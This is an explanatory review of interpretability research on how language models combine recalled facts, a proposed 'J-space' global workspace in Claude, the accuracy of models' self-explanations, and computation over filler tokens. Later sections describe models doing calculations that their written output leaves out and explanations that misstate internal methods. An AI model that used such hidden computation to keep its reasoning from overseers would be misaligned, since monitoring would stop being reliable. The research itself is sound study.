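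The training data also included two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the sets, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. The models were tested on two-hop questions about these 243 sets, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

The four models could recall the separate facts and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all four did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers taken from other questions. Later papers call this failure the *two-hop curse*.

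Layer order doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If the model stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama by training layers 0–12 on the marriages and layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, but accuracy stayed at chance. In another experiment, they trained a middle layer to represent the bridge entity, which Llama learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

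Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence for two-step reasoning, though, because the model could have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing.

The best evidence came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No text had linked her to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model had to connect them through Scala.

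Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If these rates are independent, it could recall both facts for about 64% of the questions and combined them in roughly a third of those cases. This is far from reliable, but it shows that the model can combine two facts in a single forward pass.

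### Saying a fact and using it

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity needs two different representations. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training rewards it for producing the word "Hay". But to look up Hay's birthplace, the model needs the representation it forms when "Hay" appears in a text, and a vector suited to producing the name may work poorly for that lookup.

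*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea by editing real facts. Suppose a model learns through fine-tuning that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It can state the new citizenship, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's head of state. In 25–56% of their errors, the fine-tuned models answered with the new bridge entity, such as "Japan".

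Shi examined the vector at the end of phrases like "the country of citizenship of [person]". Fine-tuning did not move this vector closer to the model's normal representation of the new country. When Shi replaced the vector with that representation in Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28 to 0.54–0.55, depending on how the model had learned the fact. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. The second lookup therefore still worked, and the errors came mainly from its input.

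In the unedited models, inserting the right entity helped only in the early to middle layers (layers 2–10 of 28 in Qwen2.5). This fits the older finding that a bridge entity can appear in too late a layer for the model to retrieve the second fact.

Shi then added a term to the training loss that addresses the fault directly:

**reading loss = |h − e|² ÷ |e|²**

Here h is the vector at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person's name]", and e is the original model's vector for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The loss is zero when the two vectors are identical. Another term keeps the vectors for other people's countries close to their original values. The full method, LEGIBLE, does not train on two-hop questions.

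The table shows accuracy on 213 questions in which the edited fact supplies the bridge entity:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with its own facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the fact | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning-style examples (CaKE) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Changing the internal representation made a large difference, while rewording the new fact or adding examples of reasoning with it made little. The edited models even combined the new facts more often than the original models combined their own.

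LEGIBLE impairs recall of some other facts. After LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 still answered correctly for 66% of the facts it had originally learned about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning. Shi's results also concern bridge entities that the model had already learned well. They don't explain how a model could form a useful representation of Hay, whom it has learned about only from a few invented sentences.

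### What the model sees during training

Failures also occur in models that learn all their facts from scratch, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, all written as abstract symbols. The training data also contained two-hop questions, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of those questions, so the model learned these facts only on their own.

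The model's accuracy on new two-hop questions depended on whether the *second* fact had appeared in two-hop training. If it had, the model learned to answer them, and after longer training it improved even on those whose first fact had appeared only on its own. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

This seems to happen because of how the layers divide the work. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that have appeared as the second step of a two-hop question.

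One piece of evidence is that a single linear formula predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector very well for one-hop questions, but less well for two-hop questions. The researchers also tried a looped model, which sends its vectors through the same layers twice, so that a fact learned on the first pass is available on the second. For questions whose second fact had only appeared on its own in training, looping raised accuracy from near chance to 97% when the first fact had appeared in two-hop training, and to 84% when it hadn't.

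In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with ordinary sentences. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97% of one-hop questions about people who had appeared only in separate biographies, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help.

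The researchers then added texts that combine two facts about some of the people. Texts that named the friend left two-hop accuracy at 2%, but texts that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend raised it to 54%. A mixture of both kinds, written as sentences and as structured data, raised it to 76%. When a text names the friend, the model can learn two separate one-hop facts, so training may not require it to combine them.

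These gains applied to new questions about people who had appeared in such texts. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy stayed at 1–2% under every condition. The models had apparently learned something about particular people, not a general method for combining facts. Some of the extra texts also made the models worse at recalling the separate facts, probably because these texts left less room for ordinary biographies in the training data.

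### Two facts in the prompt

Models can struggle to combine two facts even when they don't have to recall either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1–2 trillion tokens of web text. One test listed the birth years of three people, followed by statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

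No model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, with about 50%. This advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Llama 3 8B had some success when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the prompt, even though it is about the same size as Allen-Zhu's model. But Llama had much more training, including further training to follow instructions. The tests also differ, and success here means only that accuracy was above zero. Allen-Zhu's result shows that a trillion tokens of good web text may not be enough for a model of this size to learn the skill, and he recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in training.

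### Size, exposure and the kind of fact

Size explains only part of the difference between these results. On real-world questions, Balesni and colleagues saw signs that larger models need written reasoning less. But GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 8B on pairs of invented facts, and making GPT-2 six times larger had no effect. Larger commercial models usually train on more text as well, so facts have more chances to appear together in their training data. Comparing finished models therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data. The models that researchers trained from scratch on invented facts were tiny by current standards, so a model like Claude Opus 4.5 may not fail in the same way.

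Exposure during training explains more of the pattern. Texas is a familiar bridge entity, and many texts mention its capital, governor or population in a sentence that starts with one of its cities. A model therefore has many chances to learn to use facts about Texas as a second step, but it has had none to learn to use Hay's birthplace that way.

This would also explain why an invented first fact can work with a real second one. Nadia's favourite language is new to the model, but the model may often have combined the fact of who created Scala with other facts. Zhang and colleagues' small model could likewise learn to use a new first fact as long as the second had appeared in two-hop training. The match is suggestive, but nobody has checked which combinations appeared in Llama's original training data.

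The difference between natural and invented facts may therefore come largely from how much exposure the model has had to each. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to output a new bridge entity without representing it in a form that the next lookup can use. Shi's repair works for this problem because the model has already learned the entity and has facts about it to look up.

The opposite combination, a real first fact and a new second one, would be a good test of the exposure account. If fine-tuning taught a model that the capital of Texas is Houston, the account predicts that the model would often fail to give Houston as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Shi's results, fine-tuned models answered 81–89% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came last, but this may not contradict the prediction, because the answer to those questions is the word that fine-tuning trained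 the model to say. A model that had merely become more inclined to say "Houston" would also answer correctly. Teaching the model new capitals for many states at once would make it harder to pass the test this way, because the model would have to choose the right capital.

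## Does simple recall use the same representations as reasoning?

The prompt "The capital of France is" names its subject, so the model needs only one lookup and no bridge entity. The model might therefore not need the J-space, the small part of the internal state through which swapping bridge entities had most of its effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the J-space carries concepts the model has to report or reason with flexibly, while routine processing runs outside it. The researchers count recalling a single fact as routine, but their results only partly support this.

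### Where the J-space operates and how much fits into it

The J-space is the set of positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. The limit matters because there are more of these vectors than dimensions, so sums of many vectors can reach practically any point. If the limit were one, the J-space would be a set of separate rays, one for each word, with nearly all of the full space between them.

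In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives coherent readings only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The paper calls this band the workspace. In earlier layers the readings are mostly noise, and in later layers they turn into predictions of the next token.

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position in the band. The researchers counted them by adding vectors to the approximation until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. Together, they never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. (The 10–15% in the two-hop experiments referred to averaged directions for single concepts, not to whole vectors.) Because variance depends on the square of length, a component with 10% of the variance is still about √0.1 ≈ 32% as long as the whole vector.

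Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The lens was apparently showing one idea, "animals", as many words.

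The boundary at 38% could be an artefact of the lens, so the researchers also tested for it without the lens. They mixed the embeddings of two countries and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, a mixture with 40% of one country produced a vector roughly 40% of the way towards that country's normal vector. From about the 38% mark, the vector was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch at some threshold. Something does seem to change at this depth, but the part of the vector outside the J-space also became close to one country only slightly later, so the change isn't specific to the J-space.

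The model's parameters also act differently on J-lens vectors than on other directions. In the middle band, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads specialized in copying these vectors from one position to another. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the lens remained when the researchers switched off these heads, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Switching off the copying heads changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, so most text prediction doesn't depend on this copying.

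### Swapping France for China

A concept the model can use flexibly should work as the input to many lookups. To test this, the researchers used prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They swapped the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" at every token position in a range of middle layers, using the same swap for every question. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, adds a question about currency, for which the swap changed the answer to "Yuan".

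The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four questions in each category. Each item can replace any of the other three, which gives 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. The answer that fitted the new item ranked first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the amounts subtracted and added, which goes beyond a plain exchange, raised this to 101 (53%).

These averages combine categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, though animal swaps rarely worked. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the new answer often appeared lower in the ranking.

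Success depended on how closely the model's normal vectors matched the J-lens vector for the original item. The match was best for countries and worst for number words. The experiment doesn't show whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside a workspace of some kind, but in directions that don't match the words "two" or "three".

For countries, the result is quite strong evidence that the J-space can steer one-step recall. It also raises the question of how the standard account of recall can explain why the model answers "Beijing" after the swap. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the vectors at a name are usually ready by about the fifth of 32 layers. If Claude works similarly, the vector at "France" already contains "Paris" before the workspace band begins, and the swap does not remove it.

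Later layers may look up the capital again from the country's name, like the MLP in GPT-2 small that Lv and colleagues compare to a function. Alternatively, the "China" direction may raise the scores of many words associated with China, while the words "the capital of" raise the scores of capitals in general. "Beijing" would then get the highest total, as "Italy" does in the additive account of recall. The swap covers every position and a range of layers, so it would change the answer either way.

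### The language of a passage and the length of a line

In the experiment with Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language that Claude named but not the one it wrote in. The researchers also asked questions that require doing something with the language, and tested whether the model noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
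|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern appeared across eight passages, and the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks.

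The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question. The vectors at the passage still reflected Spanish words and grammar, and attention heads could read from them when the model continued the text. The result therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the label "Spanish" in the question, but it doesn't rule out a role for the J-space at the passage.

A second experiment closes most of this gap. Claude read text with lines of roughly equal length and had to continue it, which meant judging where to break the line. The lens showed no number words during this task. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties, this time at all positions, had no effect on where the line ended. When asked how long a line was, Claude normally answered "46", but after the swap it answered "65". When asked for the first letter of that number, its answer changed from "F" to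 "S". In 11 such passages, Claude used the line length in every task but depended on the J-space only when it had to state the number or work with it.

This is good evidence for a division between two ways of using the same information. It is less relevant to recalling the capital of France than it may seem, because neither task is a plain lookup about a subject that the prompt names. The question about a famous author resembles a two-hop question, with the language as its bridge entity, and continuing a text in Spanish isn't a request for a fact.

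### Removing the strongest contents

The broadest test removed J-space contents without targeting a particular concept. At each position, in a range of layers, the researchers removed the directions of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for words among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the ablation wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions differed in how many layers they covered.

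Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but it changed predictions on ordinary text much less. Where those predictions did change, the model often continued with fluent but generic text. In one passage, for example, it no longer used the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, which it normally inferred from the context.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared the results with those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

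| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the normal score, even with heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), odd one out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), sentiment, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | TriviaQA (free-form trivia), two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summaries, translation, sonnets |
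| Smaller with written steps than without | GSM8K (school mathematics), tested both ways |

The mathematics results fit the idea that written reasoning can replace some internal reasoning. But some of the difference between writing out steps and answering directly may come from the ablation's exception for likely next tokens. When the model is about to write an intermediate result, that number is a likely next token, so the ablation leaves it in place. When the model answers directly, the same number is only an internal step, and the ablation can remove it.

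### Trivia and multiple choice

The TriviaQA results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that one-step factual recall doesn't depend on the J-space, and with Anthropic's statement that the J-space "is not involved" in recalling simple facts. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and the damaged Sonnet did much worse on it than intact Haiku. The MMLU results, however, support the claim, since many MMLU questions also test factual knowledge.

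*Recognizing an answer may be easier than producing one.* MMLU questions list the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to pick it out. The five tasks on which performance held up after ablation all involve choosing a label or an option, or copying something from the text. Most of the tasks on which performance dropped require words that aren't in the prompt. Summarization fits this pattern less clearly, because much of a summary's content is in the passage, but the model still has to decide what matters and put it into new words.

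Other evidence makes this explanation plausible. Calderon and colleagues found that intact models often fail to recall facts that they can recognize in multiple-choice questions. Free recall has less margin for error, so many kinds of damage might affect it first. The researchers who ran the ablation also compared it with removing random directions, but they report that comparison for two-hop questions and ordinary text. On the fourteen tasks, they compare the ablated model with intact Haiku. The drop on TriviaQA therefore doesn't by itself show that recall especially depends on the J-space.

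Trivia questions may contain a hidden first step, because they often describe something without naming it. "Which river flows through the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics?" is a two-hop question, since answering it requires identifying the city first. The paper suggests something similar when it groups TriviaQA with tasks that require recall or writing "grounded in inferred content". If many TriviaQA questions have this form, the model would need the J-space to carry the unnamed thing, such as the city, to the next lookup.

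A smaller experiment in the paper limits this explanation. The prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and "the famous iron tower", and the model had to name the country. The researchers removed the "France" direction from roughly the first third of the workspace band. Across 63 such prompts, the model named the implied concept about as well as before. When the task was to name a *different* country, the same ablation made the model say "France" about five times as often. Removing the direction from the last third of the band made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

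So the model can identify something from a description without that thing's J-lens vector in the early part of the band, though it does seem to need the vector to avoid the obvious answer. But in this experiment the described country was the answer, and the researchers removed only one direction, whereas the broader ablation removes ten at each position, which could include clues such as "tower" and "Paris". The experiment leaves open whether the model could still answer trivia questions that need a second lookup.

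*The ablation may delete the answer itself.* The exception for likely next words appears to apply separately at each position. "Paris" is a likely next word at the end of "The capital of France is", but not right after "France". If "Paris" is among the ten strongest words in the lens at "France", the ablation would remove it there, before attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, "Paris" would also appear in the text, so the model could still recover it. This would explain why performance falls more on TriviaQA, without assuming a difference between routine and flexible thinking. How often this happens depends on how early the lens shows the answer at the subject's position.

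None of these explanations requires the model to use the J-space whenever it recalls a fact, and neither does the result of the France swap. Changing a representation can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't need that representation to recall the fact. Suppose the model can reach "Paris" either directly from the enriched name or through a lookup that reads "France" from the J-space. Removing "France" from the J-space might leave the direct route intact, so the model would still answer "Paris". But swapping in "China" could add enough support for "Beijing" to override the direct route.

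In arithmetic, changing an input in the J-space doesn't always change the result of a one-step calculation. When Sonnet 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number in the J-space had essentially no effect on the answer. Swapping the intermediate result, 21, for 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space and that its result then enters it. A country's name in a question about its capital behaves differently from the 4 and the 17, so one-step tasks may not all follow the same rule.

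Three experiments would help to settle the matter:

- Researchers could give the damaged model the same trivia questions with and without answer options. If the options restored its accuracy, the difference between TriviaQA and MMLU would lie in the format.
- They could separate questions that name their subject from questions that only describe it. The hidden-step explanation predicts much less damage for those that name it.
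- They could remove "France" from the J-space in "The capital of France is", without adding another country, and hold it out in all later layers. If the model still answered "Paris", the J-space could steer this answer without being necessary for it.

Current evidence suggests that a model can still recognize a fact after losing its strongest J-space contents, but often can't freely recall one. The researchers propose that "automatic" processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Much of TriviaQA would then not be automatic. Automatic tasks would also survive ablation by definition, so the theory needs a way to predict *in advance* which tasks will survive. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

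### The comparison with a workspace in the brain

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized systems that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, where other systems can use it for speech, reasoning and planning.

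The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of this theory based on networks of neurons. They assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of three responses that Anthropic invited and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the work "a landmark in consciousness research". They think it matters that nobody designed the J-space into the model, because this suggests that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

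Some of Dehaene and Naccache's objections led to new experiments. Their theory predicts that information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, which they call ignition. The researchers hadn't tested this in an early draft of the paper, so they added the experiment with mixtures of two countries. Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the figure of 25 concepts, since people can usually keep only three or four items in working memory. The tests with lists of words lowered the estimate to about six unrelated items.

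The researchers also tested whether two tasks would interfere with each other in Claude, as they do in people. They told Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. The answer to the calculation appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. Concentrating on two concepts without a calculation caused almost no interference. This suggests that Claude's capacity is limited, but much less so than a human's.

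Another difference is that the brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Writing a token and reading it back creates a loop of sorts, but one that carries very little information. Attention also gives the model access to the vectors at all earlier positions, so it has less need to keep information active. Finally, the theory includes separate specialist systems around the workspace, which the paper doesn't claim to have found in Claude.

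Dehaene and Naccache's comments aren't fully independent of the paper. They talked with Anthropic several times in late May and early June 2026, while the paper was still changing, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft of their commentary. These discussions improved the experiments, but they aren't a substitute for replication. In describing the ablation, Dehaene and Naccache also say that most basic abilities remain intact, but they don't discuss the poor results on TriviaQA.

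The second response, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, is more reserved. Three of them work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, and Shiller is about to join it. Butlin and colleagues welcome the research but are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace, even if the claim is only about function. They also think researchers need to clarify what it would mean for a language model to have a workspace.

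Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed the third response, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens and the prompts from its experiments.

Replicating the J-space results on open models matters especially for factual recall, because most of the detailed evidence about recall comes from open models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. The J-space results come mainly from large commercial Claude models, and the researchers don't know how the J-space changes with model size or whether small models have one. A model with 8 billion parameters might recall "Paris" much as Claude does without having an equally useful workspace.

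### Function and experience

The claim that the J-space works like a global workspace is about how the model uses information. Whether the model has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model, is a separate question on which the paper takes no position. *J-Space*, the Hugging Face article that reports trying the lens on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

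When the researchers asked Claude to describe its own stream of consciousness and removed the strongest J-space contents, it still wrote fluently but used much less language about thoughts and feelings. Other changes of the same size had little effect. The same removal also flattened Claude's description of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about anyone's experience, which could be true whether or not Claude has experiences of its own.

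How much we can learn about experience from the functional evidence depends largely on our theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is having it available in a global workspace. For them, a working equivalent in a machine counts directly towards some degree of consciousness, although they stress that Claude lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and probably any continuous sense of self. They expect some critics to argue that if Claude has a workspace and clearly feels nothing, the theory must be wrong.

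Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, but they remain very uncertain whether such models have any experience. Under theories that tie consciousness to biology or the brain's physical structure, the results would be little or no evidence of it, because the experiments examine only the model's computations.

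## How much of the computation can the answer, or the model's own account, reveal?

The answer "Austin" looks the same whether the model first identified the state as Texas or linked Dallas directly to Austin. One could ask the model which it did. Researchers can check the accuracy of such accounts in cases where they have already traced part of the internal computation, such as a simple addition.

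### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95". The graph shows two routes that run in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other route works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

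The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer, because 95 is the only number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by a few units without causing an error.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it responded with the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the graph shows no carrying step, and the description leaves out the estimate. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so the model could still do some form of carrying that the graph misses.

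Both methods give 95, so we can't tell from that answer which one was used. We might not be able to tell even from a wrong answer, because someone who forgot to carry the 1 would get 85, and so would a model whose estimate fell in the eighties.

### Why an explanation is a new prediction

To explain its answer, the model runs new forward passes on a longer text that includes the sum, the answer and the new request. It predicts each word of the explanation the same way it predicts any other word. Its training data contains many descriptions of carrying the 1 and probably very few of the method in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately.

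Suppose a person typed "95" into the model's side of the conversation and then asked how it got that number. The model would process the same text as if it had written "95" itself, so it would give every possible explanation the same probability in both cases. It has no separate record of having produced the number.

An accurate explanation is possible in principle. The system keeps the keys and values from earlier positions, so attention heads can still read what the model computed just before it wrote "95". But some component would have to find traces of the two routes and turn them into words. Training on human text doesn't reward this, because people who explain a sum describe their own method.

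A chain of thought can influence the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and uses it as input in later passes.

### Internal states that a model can report

Models can report some of their internal states. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer", and the model then said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the lens's "Soccer" vector with its "Rugby" vector, the model said "Rugby".

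That result alone isn't surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. So the researchers repeated the approach they had used for bridge entities. They built a direction for each concept without the lens, this time from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They then scaled its J-space component and the remainder to the same size and swapped each separately.

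The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents at their normal values. With pure J-lens vectors, the new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

These percentages count every trial in which the new item reached the top five, so the model didn't necessarily name it in 59% of trials. The change is still considerable, because the researchers chose items that had not been in the top ten. The original objection also partly applies, because the lens determined how to split each direction. The result shows that the reportable part of a concept is small, but the evidence would be stronger if a method unrelated to the model's outputs had picked out the same part.

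A second experiment tested whether the model could report a concept that it wasn't already about to say. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They also wrote the start of its reply, which claimed it had detected one. When they injected the "lightning" direction into the user's message, the model named lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought. It named the injected concept in more than half of the trials.

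This is better evidence of a reportable state, because the injection didn't simply make the model say "lightning" everywhere. But the prepared opening forced the model to name something, and without any injection its most likely answer was "elephant". The lens did show "elephant" at one position in the prompt, so the model may have been reporting something that was really there. The experiment tests whether a model can identify a concept, but not whether it can tell that someone has tampered with it.

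Naming a concept is also much easier than describing a procedure. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first addition seemed to happen outside the J-space, and only its result, 21, entered it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku handles 36 + 59 similarly, it could report the sum but not the two routes that led to it. This would explain why the model can give the correct answer but describe the wrong method. Researchers could test this by checking whether the estimate and the last digit ever appear in the lens.

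### Questions that change what the model represents

A question can also change the state it asks about. The same paper gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, preceded by one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model answered with an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective" in the passage. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, the lens showed "adjective" or a similar label at three positions.

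The model used the grammatical information in both cases, but it represented the label in the J-space only when it had to name it. So an accurate answer to the second question doesn't show that the label was in the J-space when the model was only predicting the next word.

A question asked before the passage can affect how the model processes it, but a question asked afterwards can't change the vectors the model has already computed at earlier positions. The model then has to construct its report from whatever information is still available at those positions, or work out the answer again.

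Still, what a model would say seems to be connected to how it behaves. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training hadn't directly targeted that behaviour. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement. The model's reports and its unverbalized reasoning therefore share some representations, even if the reports are incomplete.

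### How many steps fit into one forward pass

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything down. Each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has one attention step and one MLP step, so a forward pass can chain at most 64 such steps. The practical limit is much lower, because even turning a name into a usable vector usually takes several layers.

The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 gives a rough idea of how many layers a step can take. In Claude Opus 4.5, none of the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the lens during roughly the first third of the layers. At the position where the answer was due, 21 first ranked top about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. If each further operation took 8% of the layers, three more would fit after 21 ranked top.

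This is only an illustration, because a model might start earlier on a longer problem or have memorized part of it. It can also do some steps at the same time, so depth limits the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, not the total number of steps. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds: four additions, then two, then one.

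Written reasoning removes this limit by feeding results back into the first layer of the network. Suppose a task needs 40 steps in sequence and the model can do four in each pass. If it writes down the result after every four steps, it can finish in ten passes. A single token carries very little information, so the model must choose what to write or spread a longer result over several tokens.

Besides the text itself, the model can use information computed at earlier positions, but only at higher layers than the ones that produced it. A vector from layer 20 at one token can't influence layer 10 at the next unless the model writes its content into the text. Adding a fixed string of dots therefore gives the model more positions to compute at, but doesn't let it carry out a longer chain of steps.

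### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

A model can also do a calculation unrelated to the text it is writing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", part of the word "crookedly".

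The lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", and in later layers "seven". In the final layers, the lens showed "edly", the next piece of the word. The model had computed both the intermediate value and the result, but wrote only the sentence it was copying. Someone who read only that sentence couldn't tell whether the model had done the calculation.

Over many trials, the researchers counted how often the target concept ranked first in the lens at any layer or position. It did so in a substantial share of trials when the prompt asked for it, but almost never otherwise. Larger models generally succeeded more often.

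Models are less able to keep a concept out of their computation than to bring one in. When told to ignore a concept, a model represented it less often than when told to focus on it, but more often than when given no instruction. "Don't think about" worked even less well than "ignore". When a model failed to suppress the concept, the lens sometimes showed the word "damn".

The model was following an instruction in all these tests. The results show that the text can leave out a computation entirely, but not how often models do unrelated calculations when nobody asks them to.

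### Computation across dots

Some models also make use of meaningless text between a question and its answer, such as a row of dots, the numbers from 1 upwards or the letters of the alphabet. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) calls such text "filler".

Researchers had previously found that replacing written reasoning with dots gave commercial models no benefit. Later models do benefit. According to a result that Brauer and colleagues cite, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that need three facts from 18% to 34%. In their own July 2026 study, they tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five worked examples that also contained filler:

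| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a recalled name, such as the capital of an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The benefit was largest on the equations. In one problem, the model is given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. To find 3da − 79, it has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order.

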